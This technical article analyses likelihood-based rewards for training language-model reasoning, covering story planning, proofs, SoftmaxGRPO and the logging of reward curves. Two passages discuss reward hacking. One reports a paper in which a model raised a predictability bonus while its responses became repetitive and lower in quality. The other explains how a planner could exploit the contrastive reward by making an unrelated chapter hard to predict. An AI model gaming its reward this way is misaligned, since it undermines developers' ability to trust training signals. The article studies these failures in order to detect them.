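Gurung and Lapata trained the planner with the piecewise reward because large improvements were rare at first. They report no run with the raw reward, so it is unclear how much the thresholds helped. They still used the raw percentage to choose the final model, picking the version with the highest average improvement on the four validation books.

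They also trained a 3-billion-parameter planner, with a frozen 3-billion-parameter scorer. The table gives the average improvement in percent on the test books.

| Genre | 7 billion, untrained | 7 billion, trained | 3 billion, untrained | 3 billion, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68 | 1.68 | −0.32 | 0.09 |
| Fantasy | 0.50 | 1.11 | −0.35 | −0.09 |
| Romance | 0.27 | 0.91 | −0.50 | −0.18 |
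| Historical | −0.33 | 0.60 | −0.82 | −0.14 |

Training helped in every genre and at both model sizes, although the test set had only four books, and a genre may be represented by just one. The smaller model's plans still made prediction worse on average in three of the four genres, so many of its groups probably earned only zeros under the piecewise reward. A raw reward might have helped the smaller model a good deal, or the model may have been too weak to plan well.

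Two of Gurung and Lapata's practical lessons also concern low rewards at the start of training. The plan comes at the end of the reasoning, so a tight length limit could cut it off and leave the sample with a poor reward. Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens stopped the reward from settling early at a low value. They also found it worthwhile to adjust the prompt until the untrained model had a better chance of earning some reward. This adjustment was worthwhile partly because of the thresholds, since a raw reward provides a training signal as soon as the plans in a group differ.

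### What readers preferred

The reward is only useful if plans that make the published chapter more probable also lead to better new chapters. To test this, Gurung and Lapata hired people who work in creative writing to read the information about the story and choose between two possible next chapters. The test covered 20 chapters, five from each test book, with one reader for each pair.

The counts below are for the 7-billion-parameter model and follow from the percentages that Gurung and Lapata report with and without ties.

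| First option against second | First preferred | No preference | Second preferred | First option's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained planning, no planning | 13 | 3 | 4 | 76.5% |
| Trained planning, untrained planning | 11 | 3 | 6 | 64.7% |
| Untrained planning, no planning | 12 | 2 | 6 | 66.7% |
| Trained planning, supervised fine-tuning | 18 | 0 | 2 | 90.0% |
| No planning, supervised fine-tuning | 17 | 0 | 3 | 85.0% |

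The second row matters most for judging the reward, because both models in it write a plan and only one was trained. If readers had no preference, a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 6 would occur about a third of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 would occur about 5 percent of the time. The experiment therefore gives fair evidence that trained planning beats no planning, but only weak evidence that the training itself improved the chapters.

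Readers preferred trained planning to no planning mainly for its creativity and language. It won about 80 percent of the decided comparisons on each of these, but only 53 percent on plot and 47 percent on characters. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it won only 53 percent of the decided comparisons overall.

Individual judgements were also noisy. In a separate check, three readers judged each of 20 pairs, and their agreement on overall quality had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In early tests, however, readers always preferred the novelist's own chapter to one from a model.

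Gurung and Lapata then checked whether the improvement score predicted these preferences. Across 60 judgements, the rank correlation was 0.33, with a p-value of 0.01. The judgements covered the same 20 chapters three times, so they weren't fully independent and the p-value is probably too small. The improvement score seems to predict what readers like, but only weakly. Because the correlation pools all the plans, it doesn't show whether readers care about gains beyond 2 percent, where the piecewise reward stops rising, so it can't be used to decide where a reward should level off.

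Supervised fine-tuning did badly because the model repeated itself heavily. Readers still rejected its chapters after Gurung and Lapata automatically cut the obvious loops, and they blame overfitting to a small dataset of about a thousand chapters. With so little data, using the reference texts to teach the model to plan worked much better than training it to reproduce them.

### Generic advice and the contrastive reward

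*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025), a later paper by the same group, reports that the original reward led the trained planner to produce repetitive reasoning full of generic writing advice. The planner's average reward could not reveal this weakness. The group noticed it while preparing experiments for the paper, which is mainly about LiteReason, a method that saves computation by replacing some of the written reasoning with vectors that the model doesn't turn into words.

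One of their examples is a plan for a chapter of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*, in which the police question a young woman named Louise. The plan mentions this scene but repeats several times that the chapter ends near the story's conclusion and leaves the reader eager for more. In its reasoning before the plan, the model left the placeholder "Source A says X" where it should have cited a fact about the story.

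A generic plan can still earn a reward. A few remarks about tension and family trauma may make almost any chapter of a novel slightly more probable, and the piecewise reward is 0.5 for an improvement of only 0.05 percent. It is no higher for a specific plan that achieves a 0.9 percent improvement. The raw reward would be higher for the specific plan in this case, but it would also be higher for generic advice whenever that advice helped more.

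Gurung and colleagues therefore subtracted part of the improvement that the same plan gives to an unrelated chapter. If $y'$ is a random chapter from another book, the contrastive reward is

$$R_{\text{contr}} = I(x,y,a) - \gamma\, I(x,y',a),$$

with $\gamma=0.5$ in all their runs. Suppose a generic plan improves the prediction of both chapters by 0.6 percent, while a specific plan improves the true chapter by 0.5 percent and makes the unrelated one 0.2 percent worse. The original raw reward prefers the generic plan, and the piecewise reward gives both plans 0.5. The contrastive reward is 0.3 for the generic plan and 0.6 for the specific one.

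All the plans in a group share the same unrelated chapter. If each plan had its own, some would score better just because their chapter was easier, which would make the advantages noisier. Gurung and colleagues report no instability with the shared chapter.

With the contrastive reward, the plan for Louise's chapter became much more concrete. An officer tells her that she has been accused of involvement in a disappearance, she answers with sarcasm, and she worries about her brother. To measure the change across many plans, Gurung and colleagues divided the number of distinct words by the total number. When the contrastive reward replaced the original one, this ratio rose from 0.046 to 0.136 for plans and from 0.072 to 0.087 for reasoning.

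The ratio for plans tripled, but part of the rise could come from shorter plans, because the ratio tends to fall as the amount of text grows. A single plan of about 100 tokens would have to use fewer than five distinct words to score 0.046, so the figure presumably comes from many plans pooled together. Pooling is useful because it also catches phrases that recur across plans.

Training with the contrastive reward raised the planner's average contrastive score on the test books from 0.067 percent for the untrained model to 0.666 percent. These scores aren't comparable with the improvements in the genre table, because they include the subtraction. In a new reader test with 20 pairs for each combination of methods, chapters from this planner ranked above those from the untrained model. The readers didn't compare the original reward with the contrastive one, so the test doesn't show whether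 the more specific plans lead to better chapters.

Subtracting the unrelated chapter's improvement also removes a safeguard. A raw improvement is normally unbounded only below, so the model can't gain from the missing bound. After the subtraction, a plan can get a large positive reward by making the unrelated chapter very hard to predict. A plan that doubled the unrelated chapter's perplexity and left the true chapter's unchanged would score +50.

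Nonsense that harmed both chapters equally wouldn't achieve this, since doubling both perplexities gives −100 + 50 = −50. A plan full of the book's own names and phrases could do better, because these fit the true chapter and clash with the unrelated one. The average of 0.666 percent gives no sign of large-scale exploitation, but capping the reward for harming the unrelated chapter would be a sensible precaution.

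### The missing test of raw against piecewise

The later experiment probably used a raw reward. Gurung and colleagues write the contrastive reward as a plain difference and mention no thresholds or caps. They use the same quantity for training and for the test scores, which they describe as unbounded. But in their appendix they also write the original reward as a raw improvement, even though the first experiment used thresholds, so the formula alone doesn't show whether the later experiment used them too.

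If the reward was raw, the experiment is useful evidence that thresholds aren't necessary. Training worked with GRPO and eight samples per prompt, half as many as in the first experiment, and started from an average score close to zero. That is the situation in which Gurung and Lapata had considered thresholds helpful.

Neither story-planning paper trains the same planner with both kinds of reward, and the experiments on proofs and other texts below don't include a likelihood reward with several thresholds. Comparing the two story papers can't isolate the effect of the reward type, because the later one also changed the group size and added the contrastive term. The comparison of word diversity is uncertain too, because if the model with the original reward was trained with thresholds, some of the gain in diversity may have come from removing them.

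A direct test would train the same planner on the same books with the piecewise reward, the raw reward and the raw reward with a floor at zero, using several random seeds for each. The average improvement on unseen books would show which reward improved chapter prediction most, and the share of groups with equal rewards would show whether thresholds had limited learning.

Readers would also have to compare the resulting chapters, and 20 pairs are too few. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 60 to 40 preference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study needs about 200 pairs in which the reader has a preference. At the rate in both papers, £14 for three comparisons, 200 comparisons would cost a little over £900.

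### Proofs and answers to instructions

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested likelihood rewards on much larger collections of long texts. NuminaProof contains about 50,000 theorems with written proofs, and Alpaca contains about 50,000 instructions with answers, most of them long. They used the same 3-billion-parameter models as for short answers, with four samples per prompt and no KL penalty. The table shows perplexity on 1,000 examples held out from each collection.

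| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 3.27 | 3.85 | 4.04 |
| Probability reward | 3.62 | 3.27 | 4.84 | 3.66 |
| Average token probability | 3.05 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 2.46 |
| Log-likelihood | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| Log-likelihood per token | 3.06 | 2.78 | 2.57 | 2.44 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 2.78 | 2.57 | 2.45 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 |

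The models learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues had expected. A 300-token proof has a probability of only about $10^{-168}$ at the untrained Llama model's average log-likelihood. On Alpaca, the probability reward made Llama worse and Qwen somewhat better. Alpaca includes some short answers whose probabilities are not close to zero, which may explain both changes.

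Log-likelihood did as well as supervised fine-tuning in all four cases. The average token probability reward, which is always between 0 and 1, came within 0.03 of it. The failure of the probability reward therefore doesn't show that bounded rewards fail in general.

The prediction term of the gradient explains most of this pattern. With log-likelihood it resembles supervised fine-tuning, and with the probability reward it vanishes on long texts. With the average token probability, it is

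$$\frac1T\sum_t p_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the reference text's token $t$. This term doesn't vanish. It only gives less weight to tokens that the model predicts poorly.

Training resembled supervised fine-tuning even more as it went on, because the reasoning shrank to a few words with nearly every reward that worked. The good perplexities are therefore mostly evidence for the supervised part of the objective, and provide little evidence about whether a raw log-likelihood is a good reward for comparing pieces of reasoning.

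For the same reason, the result doesn't carry over to a piecewise reward. A piecewise reward is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient with respect to the reference text's probability is zero there. Even if the scorer were the model in training, a piecewise reward would provide no supervised update. The model could improve only by learning better reasoning, which it failed to do in these experiments.

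In the experiments of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, log-likelihood training lowered Llama's perplexity by 16 percent on proofs and 34 percent on Alpaca. The scorer learned what the reference texts look like, and the model also dropped reasoning that had made them harder to predict. In story planning, trained plans lowered the perplexity of chapters by about 1 percent, but the scorer was frozen, so the whole gain had to come from the plan. A small gain with a frozen scorer can therefore be better evidence of useful planning than a large gain with a scorer that is still learning.

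Longer training might change these results. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that Tang and colleagues saw JEPO eventually overtake supervised fine-tuning on long answers, in runs about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The comparison on long texts also measures only how well the models predict the reference proof, so it is unclear how much better any of them became at writing proofs. A model could get better at predicting the usual phrases of a proof without getting better at finding the argument.

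### Likelihood baselines and softmax advantages

*SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) included likelihood rewards among the baselines for a new way of computing advantages. It tested two versions, the log-likelihood of the reference answer and its negative perplexity, and reported the better one for each task. Under GRPO, the second version is equivalent to the raw option for story planning without a floor. The paper doesn't say which version it reported for each task, so its results can't show which is better.

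The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, trained on five tasks. Three have checkable answers and are scored by the percentage correct: GSM8K, Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24) and DeepMath, a collection of harder maths problems. The other two are writing poems and summarising council meetings from the MeetingBank dataset. Another language model graded the poems and summaries from 0 to 100.

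| Training | GSM8K | Countdown | DeepMath | Poems | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 35 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.3 | 40.7 | 35.7 | 53.7 | 55 |
| Likelihood reward | 71.2 | 2.2 | 37.7 | no result | no result |
| Text overlap, GRPO | 64.0 | 45.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 | 62 |
| Text overlap, SoftmaxGRPO | 71.0 | 48.4 | 39.7 | 68.0 | 70 |
| Answer checker, GRPO | 73.5 | 57.7 | 50.9 | does not apply | does not apply |

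The likelihood reward was nearly as good as a checker on GSM8K, much worse on DeepMath and useless on Countdown. It may have failed on Countdown because a puzzle often has several solutions, and the reward credits only the one in the dataset. That can't be the whole explanation, because the text-overlap reward, which measures how many words and sequences an answer shares with the reference, also relies on a single solution and reached 45.1 percent.

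There are no likelihood results for poems and meetings, the two tasks most relevant to long texts. The overlap reward worked on both. It lies between 0 and 1 and, unlike a piecewise reward, distinguishes small differences. It also scores what the model wrote, whereas a likelihood reward scores the reference text.

The two overlap rows use the same reward, and Hernandez and colleagues matched the other training settings, so only the method of turning the reward into advantages differs. Changing that method raised the score for poems from 54.6 to 68.0, so it can evidently matter a great deal. A second language model gave lower grades but still placed SoftmaxGRPO above the baseline. The grades also agreed fairly well with those of one human rater, with correlations of 0.74 for poems and 0.89 for meetings on 30 texts each.

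SoftmaxGRPO gives each sample a weight that grows exponentially with its reward:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} e^{R_j/\tau}},\qquad A_i=G\,w_i-1.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favours the best samples. The weights add up to one, so an advantage always lies between −1 and $G-1$, however extreme the reward. Hernandez and colleagues didn't combine this formula with a log-likelihood reward, but its effect on the four samples used earlier is easy to calculate.

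| Log-likelihood | $\tau=0.3$ | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | +2.99 | +2.47 | +0.46 |
| −42 | −0.99 | −0.53 | +0.20 |
| −44 | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.02 |
| −54 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.64 |

At the temperature of 0.3 that Hernandez and colleagues used for poems and meetings, the model would learn only from the best of the four samples. The researchers recommend temperatures of 0.1 to 0.3 for rewards between 0 and 1, and warn against using the same values for unbounded rewards. Log-likelihoods on long texts would need a much higher temperature. At a temperature of 10, the four samples keep their order and the second-best still gets a positive advantage.

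Hernandez and colleagues prove that with very large groups and bounded rewards, their update follows the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{R/\tau}]$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. If $R$ is the log-likelihood and $\tau=1$, then $e^{R/\tau}$ is the probability of the reference text. This probability can't exceed 1, so the argument still works even though log-likelihoods are unbounded. The objective becomes the logarithm of the average probability, which JEPO also approximates. Hernandez and colleagues' method treats the reward as a constant, so it would train only the reasoning and leave out the supervised part.

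This formula also handles very bad samples better than GRPO does. The weight of a sample with an extremely low log-likelihood approaches zero, and the gaps between the other samples don't shrink. A raw log-likelihood reward with softmax advantages and a suitable temperature might therefore keep most of the useful differences without a hand-set schedule, but this combination would need to be tested on long texts.

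## Training logs: how a few samples can dominate the average reward

A raw reward can produce sound updates even if its training curve is almost impossible to read. The advantages compare each sample only with others for the same prompt, but the plotted curve usually averages the raw rewards over every prompt in the batch. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training program, defines the logged reward as this average. The program also logs the standard deviation of the rewards, but not the median or quantiles.

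### One sample in 64

Suppose a batch contains 64 plans in four groups of 16, and the reward is the raw percentage improvement in perplexity. Sixty-three plans improve the prediction of their chapters by 0.02 percent, and one improves it by 6 percent. The average is

$$\frac{63\times 0.02+6}{64}=0.113.$$

The median reward is 0.02, and the one good plan supplies 83 percent of the total. If the next batch contains no such plan, the average falls by about four fifths, to 0.02, even though the model hasn't changed.

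GRPO gives the plan at 6 percent an advantage of +3.87, the largest possible in a group of 16, and the other 15 plans in its group −0.26 each. Within each of the other three groups, all the rewards are equal, so those groups contribute nothing to the update. The model learns to write more plans like the good one. A score of 60 percent would have led to the same update, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

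The manual also describes an optional setting that divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch. With that setting, one extreme sample shrinks the advantages in every group, so it can distort the update as well as the average reward.

To picture a whole curve, suppose each plan has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching 6 percent and otherwise scores 0.02.

| Plans at 6% in the batch | Chance | Average improvement (%) |
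|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.5% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 37.1% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 0.21 |
| 3 or more | 7.9% | 0.30 or more |

The curve would jump among these values even if the model never changed. If training doubled the improvement of the ordinary plans, from 0.02 to 0.04 percent, the median would double immediately. The average would rise by only 0.02, while its standard deviation from batch to batch is 0.093. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would require averaging about 180 batches from before the change and 180 from after it.

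These numbers are invented, but real averages can be this small. Gurung and colleagues measured an average contrastive score of 0.067 percent before training. If the other 63 samples in a 64-sample batch averaged that score, one sample at 6 percent would more than double the batch average. Their reward is also noisy because it depends on which unrelated chapter the program happens to draw for each prompt.

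A very bad sample can distort the average even more, since percentage improvement has no lower limit. Suppose that reasoning improves the prediction of 63 short answers by 1 percent each and doubles the perplexity of a 64th. The average improvement is then −0.58 percent. Someone who saw only the curve would think that reasoning made predictions worse, although it improved 63 of the 64.

### What the piecewise curve measures

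With VR-CLI's thresholds, the 63 ordinary plans in the first example receive a reward of 0 and the good one receives 1. The average is 1/64, or about 0.016, and a single sample can change it by at most that amount.

Let $s_{0.05}$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the shares of samples that reach 0.05, 1 and 2 percent. The average piecewise reward is exactly

$$0.5\,s_{0.05}+0.4\,s_1+0.1\,s_2.$$

The average piecewise reward can be read as a weighted count of the samples that pass each threshold, so different batches can give the same average. An average of 0.5 could mean that every plan lies between 0.05 and 1 percent, in which case the model learns nothing, or that half the plans in each group reach 2 percent and the rest fall below 0.05 percent, which gives a strong training signal.

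The weights also change the shape of the curve, making steady improvement look like a slowdown. Suppose a model trains on the raw reward, and all its plans improve steadily by half a percentage point every 100 steps. The piecewise score would reach 0.5 at step 10, 0.9 at step 200 and 1 at step 400. It would then stay flat until step 1,000, while the improvement grew from 2 to 5 percent.

If the model trains on the piecewise reward itself, the flat part of the curve reflects a loss of training signal. But the plans' raw improvement could then drift from 5 percent down to 2.1 percent without moving the curve. Gurung and Lapata report the trained model's raw improvement on the test books, and logging it during training as well would reveal such a drop.

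### Long texts and the choice of average

When the reward is a summed log-likelihood, long reference texts can dominate the average even if every sample is ordinary. At the untrained Llama model's average per-token rates, a five-token answer has a log-likelihood of about −21 and a 300-token proof about −390. A batch of 64 short answers averages −21. Replacing four of them with proofs lowers the average to −44, and those four samples supply 55 percent of the total. The curve can therefore rise or fall with the mix of texts in each batch.

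Rewarding the gain in log-likelihood over no reasoning removes much of this effect, because a long proof has a low log-likelihood with or without reasoning. Some of the effect remains, because long texts can also have larger gains and losses.

Another remedy is to divide by length, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. The per-token average divides the total log-likelihood of all the texts by their total number of tokens. The per-answer average divides each text's log-likelihood by its own length, then averages the results over texts. The table shows both averages for a dataset of one five-token answer and one 300-token proof.

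| Average | At the start | Answer gains 1 nat per token | Proof gains 0.1 nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-likelihood | −205.5 | −203.0 | −190.5 |
| Per token | −1.35 | −1.33 | −1.25 |
| Per answer | −2.75 | −2.25 | −2.70 |

The large gain on the short answer barely changes the per-token average but raises the per-answer average substantially. When a dataset mixes short and long texts, its log therefore needs a separate curve for each.

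Perplexity can also be averaged in more than one way. Kwiatkowski and colleagues take the exponential of the negative of the per-answer average, which gives the geometric mean of the texts' perplexities. For four texts with perplexities of 2, 2, 2 and 1,000, the geometric mean is about 9.5, while the arithmetic mean is 251.5, almost all of it from the last text.

Even within a single long text, an average can hide where the reasoning helps. Ranard asked models to forecast the next passage at 661 points in 40 technical papers. The forecasts helped most near the beginning of the true passage, and the average gain shrank as he scored more tokens. A separate curve for the first 50 or 100 tokens would show such an early gain more clearly.

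Length can also make reward logs harder to interpret outside language training. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, which documents a framework for training in simulators, warns that the logged reward is hard to read as performance because the framework divides it by episode length. It recommends the success rate instead. Chapters and proofs have no success rate, so training on them requires another measure whose meaning stays fixed.

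### A few badly predicted tokens

Within one text, a few tokens can outweigh all the others. Ranard's main experiment used 1,363 equations from 138 recent physics and mathematics papers. A model received the preceding text and the first part of an equation, then wrote a forecast of the rest. A separate scorer computed the likelihood of the true ending given the forecast. Ranard compared this with the likelihood when the scorer instead received a similar amount of recent text from the paper.

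A good forecast can increase the penalty for a later mistake. When a forecast matches several tokens of the true equation, the scorer assigns a higher probability to the forecast's next tokens. If the paper then writes $A+B$ where the forecast has $B+A$, the paper's tokens get a lower log-likelihood than they would have without a forecast, although the two expressions are equal.

Suppose a forecast raises the log-likelihood of 39 tokens from −0.5 to −0.3 each but lowers that of a fortieth from −2 to −12. The average change is −0.055 nats per token, so the forecast appears harmful. If we count every value below −2 as −2, as Ranard does in his main score, the average change is +0.195.

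The table shows how much this choice mattered in his results. Each number is the average gain over recent text, in nats per token, with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the scorer. The words after the model names are settings for how much each model reasons.

| Forecasts from | Raw | Floor at −5 | Floor at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | +0.134 | +0.236 | +0.201 |
| Opus 4.7, medium | +0.106 | +0.211 | +0.184 |
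| GPT-5.4 nano, high | −0.048 | +0.079 | +0.108 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, low | −0.089 | +0.040 | +0.080 |

The small model's forecasts do worse than recent text on the raw score but better when the score has a floor. A second, much larger scorer showed the same reversal with the floor at −2. The floor doesn't change the ranking of the models, so a raw average can still be good enough for comparing them while misleading readers about whether a typical forecast helps.

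The average of a reward with a floor can rise while the worst predictions stay as bad as before, so it makes sense to plot the raw average next to it. In the experiment on longer passages, Ranard fine-tuned one scorer to use forecasts and another to use extra recent text, training both mainly on the score with a floor. The forecast scorer did better on that score, most clearly over short stretches, but not on the raw score, and neither scorer had learned to handle the worst tokens.

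### A few good pieces of reasoning

The log-likelihood of a reference answer also depends on which piece of reasoning the model samples. Kwiatkowski and colleagues estimated it in two ways. The one-sample estimate is the log-likelihood after a single piece of reasoning. The 32-sample estimate is the logarithm of the answer's average probability over 32 pieces. The table gives both, in nats per token.

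| Model and dataset | Probability reward, 1 sample | Probability reward, 32 samples | Log-likelihood reward, 1 sample | Log-likelihood reward, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | −1.97 | −1.32 | −0.79 | −0.68 |
| Qwen, MATH | −1.77 | −1.03 | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | −2.32 | −1.63 | −0.83 | −0.79 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | −2.73 | −1.68 | −0.59 | −0.56 |

For the Llama model trained on MATH, the gap between the estimates is 0.65 nats after training with the probability reward but only 0.11 nats after training with the log-likelihood reward. The log-likelihood reward penalizes reasoning that makes the right answer almost impossible, so training with it probably leaves fewer samples with extremely low scores.

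The average log-likelihood can differ from the logarithm of the average probability when a few pieces of reasoning are far better than the rest. Suppose 31 pieces give a one-token answer a probability of 0.01 and one gives it 0.9. The average log-likelihood is −4.46, but the logarithm of the average probability is −3.28. The one good piece accounts for 74 percent of the total probability. Without it, both numbers would be −4.61.

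A few terrible samples can pull down an average of log-likelihoods, while a few excellent ones can dominate an average of probabilities. A large gap between the two estimates doesn't prove that lucky samples are responsible, since the gap would also be large if half the reasoning were good and half bad. Logging the best sample's share of the total probability would distinguish these cases.

The gap almost disappeared on long texts. After training with the probability reward, Llama still wrote about 470 tokens of reasoning before each proof, but the two estimates differed by only 0.0009 nats per token, or about 0.27 nats for a 300-token proof. The model evidently predicted the proof about equally well whichever reasoning it sampled, so chance differences in the reasoning explain little of the variation in such a log.

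### How bounded curves can mislead

Bounding the reward prevents single samples from dominating the curve, but the average still depends on which problems the model trains on. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 maths model on seven different sets of problems. They chose three of the sets by ranking problems by how strongly each activated 46 attention heads, parts of the network that seem to matter for reasoning. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and each group contained 16 samples.

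| Training problems | Final average reward | Groups with equal rewards | The same share if all problems were equally hard | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected olympiad problems | 0.775 | 7% | 1.7% | 85.4 |
| Middle tenth of the ranking | 0.485 | 24% | below 0.1% | 83.5 |
| Random tenth | 0.470 | 40% | below 0.1% | 83.8 |
| Strongest activation | 0.362 | 44% | 0.1% | 84.3 |
| Strongest activation of random heads | 0.296 | 33% | 0.4% | 85.7 |
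| Weakest activation | 0.265 | 28% | 0.7% | 85.8 |
| All problems | 0.200 | 53% | 2.8% | 83.7 |

The model trained on the weakest-activation problems had one of the lowest rewards but the highest accuracy on GSM8K. The correlation between training reward and later accuracy was −0.18 across all runs and +0.03 across the averages for the seven sets. Chen and colleagues conclude that training reward doesn't predict how well a model will do on other problems.

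That conclusion is reasonable when comparing runs on different problems, where a low reward may only mean that the problems were hard. But the correlation doesn't show that higher reward leads to worse models. A value of −0.18 could easily arise by chance, even if it included all 58 runs in the study. The sets also differed by only about 2 points on GSM8K, roughly as much as repeated runs on the weakest-activation set differed from each other, so there was little real difference to predict.

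The study also does not test whether a single run's curve tracks progress, as the average probability of the reference answer seemed to do in VeriFree's training log.

The fourth column comes from a formula that Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, give for binary rewards. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ rewards in its group are equal is

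$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

If the problems were all equally hard, an average reward of 0.2 would mean that only about 2.8 percent of groups had all correct or all incorrect answers. The actual figure was 53 percent, so the model can't have solved each problem about one time in five. At most 20 percent of the groups can have contained only correct answers, so at least 33 percent must have contained only incorrect ones, which the average reward alone doesn't show.

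Choosing problems during training can also flatten the curve of a bounded reward. Mahrooghi and colleagues train a small model to pick questions whose rewards should vary most within a group. For a binary reward, these are questions the main model solves about half the time. If the selection worked perfectly, the average reward would stay near 0.5 even as the main model improved. In their tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 52.6 percent accuracy on held-out problems with this method and 48.3 percent with ordinary GRPO.

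A model can also learn to raise a bounded score without doing the task better. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* gives an example from a task in which a program checks whether responses follow instructions.

In this 2026 paper, each response that passed the check received a predictability bonus equal to a constant times the exponential of its average log-likelihood per token. Training raised that average from −1.50 to −0.68, so the exponential rose from 0.22 to 0.51, and a plot of the bonus would have looked like steady progress. Meanwhile, the rated quality of the responses fell from 3.98 to 1.91, and the responses became very repetitive and more than three times as long.

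The bonus scored the model's own response, which the model can make arbitrarily predictable, whereas it can't change a reference text. Even so, the experiment is a good reason to log the length and repetitiveness of outputs under any reward. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.713 to 0.177, a clear warning sign that would not have been visible in the bonus curve.

### What to log

A program can compute most of the useful quantities from the rewards it already has, without extra samples. The table shows these quantities for the batch with 63 plans at 0.02 percent and one at 6 percent.

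| Quantity | Value in the example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.113 | The average raw reward, including rare successes and failures |
| Median | 0.02 | How a typical sample is doing |
| 10th and 90th percentiles | 0.02 and 0.02 | Whether a change extends beyond a few samples |
| Largest sample's share of the total | 83% | Whether the mean depends on one sample |
| Groups with equal rewards | 3 of 4 | How many prompts provide no training signal |
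| Samples at or above 0.05, 1 and 2% | 1.6% each | How many samples show a small, medium or large improvement |

The median shouldn't replace the mean. Reinforcement learning often starts from rare successes, and the median doesn't move until about half the samples have changed. If a tenth of the plans began to improve prediction by 6 percent, the median would stay at 0.02, but the mean and the highest percentiles would rise.

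The largest sample's share of the total reward can be misleading when some rewards are negative, because gains and losses may cancel. With 31 samples at +1, 32 at −1 and one at +2, the total is 1, so the +2 sample's share would be 200 percent. Dividing its absolute value by the sum of all the absolute values gives a more sensible 3 percent.

Hugging Face's program logs the share of samples in groups where all rewards are equal. verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026), written for training image generators with GRPO, recommends treating a share that stays above about 0.5 as a sign that rewards have saturated or that the tasks have the wrong difficulty. It also recommends logging the average standard deviation of rewards within groups, which tends to fall before this share rises.

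The second quantity is more useful for raw rewards, which are almost never exactly equal. The standard deviation of the whole batch can't replace it. In the batch with 60 short answers and four proofs, the batch's standard deviation would be about 89 nats even if every piece of reasoning for a given prompt had the same score.

RLinf logs the largest, average and smallest advantages. Under GRPO the average is always zero, so its curve is uninformative. A largest advantage close to $\sqrt{G-1}$ means that one sample's reward is far above the rest of its group, relative to the differences among the others. It doesn't show whether the gap is 6 percentage points or 0.006, so interpreting it also requires the raw rewards.

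The best evidence of progress comes from a fixed set of held-out prompts that the model tries at regular intervals. Comparing each prompt's new score with its earlier one keeps differences in difficulty between texts from adding noise. In Ranard's data, for example, the average gains for GPT-5.5 with high and medium reasoning each had a standard error of 0.006. If the two averages were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.0085. Comparing the settings equation by equation reduced it to 0.003, which would otherwise have required roughly eight times as many equations.

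The per-prompt differences should also be plotted as a distribution. High reasoning beat medium reasoning by 0.004 nats on average, but with the Qwen scorer it did better on only 39 percent of the equations, and the median difference was zero. So the small average gain doesn't mean that most forecasts improved. By contrast, the whole distribution shifted between GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.5.

Sampling several pieces of reasoning for each held-out prompt reduces the remaining noise. Gurung and colleagues report a standard error of 0.01 for their trained planner's average score of 0.666 percent. The standard error seems to come from repeated evaluations on the same chapters, so it measures noise from sampling plans, not uncertainty about other books. If the scorer is the model being trained, even a steady held-out curve needs a comparison with a model trained without reasoning.

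Finally, a developer can train on the raw reward and compute a bounded score only for display. VR-CLI's thresholds would work well for this, preferably plotted as three curves showing the share of samples that reach 0.05, 1 and 2 percent. No single sample could then distort the plot, and the thresholds wouldn't discard any training signal. If nearly all samples passed the top threshold, the developer could add a higher one and redraw the curves from the stored rewards.

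## Tests of whether the reasoning helps

A training curve can rise while the reasoning contributes nothing, even if the curve is smooth, free of outliers and measured on held-out prompts. If the scorer is the model in training, the prediction term of the gradient trains it on the format and wording of the reference texts, which raises the reward whatever the reasoning contains. Freezing the scorer removes this cause, but a planner can still earn reward with generic hints, so Gurung and colleagues added their contrastive term.

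Developers therefore need to test separately whether the reasoning helps. A simple test compares the model's final score with that of a model trained on the same reference texts without reasoning.

### How much of the rise needs reasoning

The results of Kwiatkowski and colleagues allow this comparison for short answers and for proofs. The table gives average log-likelihoods in nats per token.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Log-likelihood reward | Supervised, no reasoning | Total rise | Rise beyond supervised |
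|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | −4.21 | −0.79 | −0.97 | 3.42 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, MATH | −2.19 | −0.44 | −0.69 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | −4.92 | −0.83 | −1.01 | 4.09 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | −2.57 | −0.59 | −0.76 | 1.98 | 0.17 |
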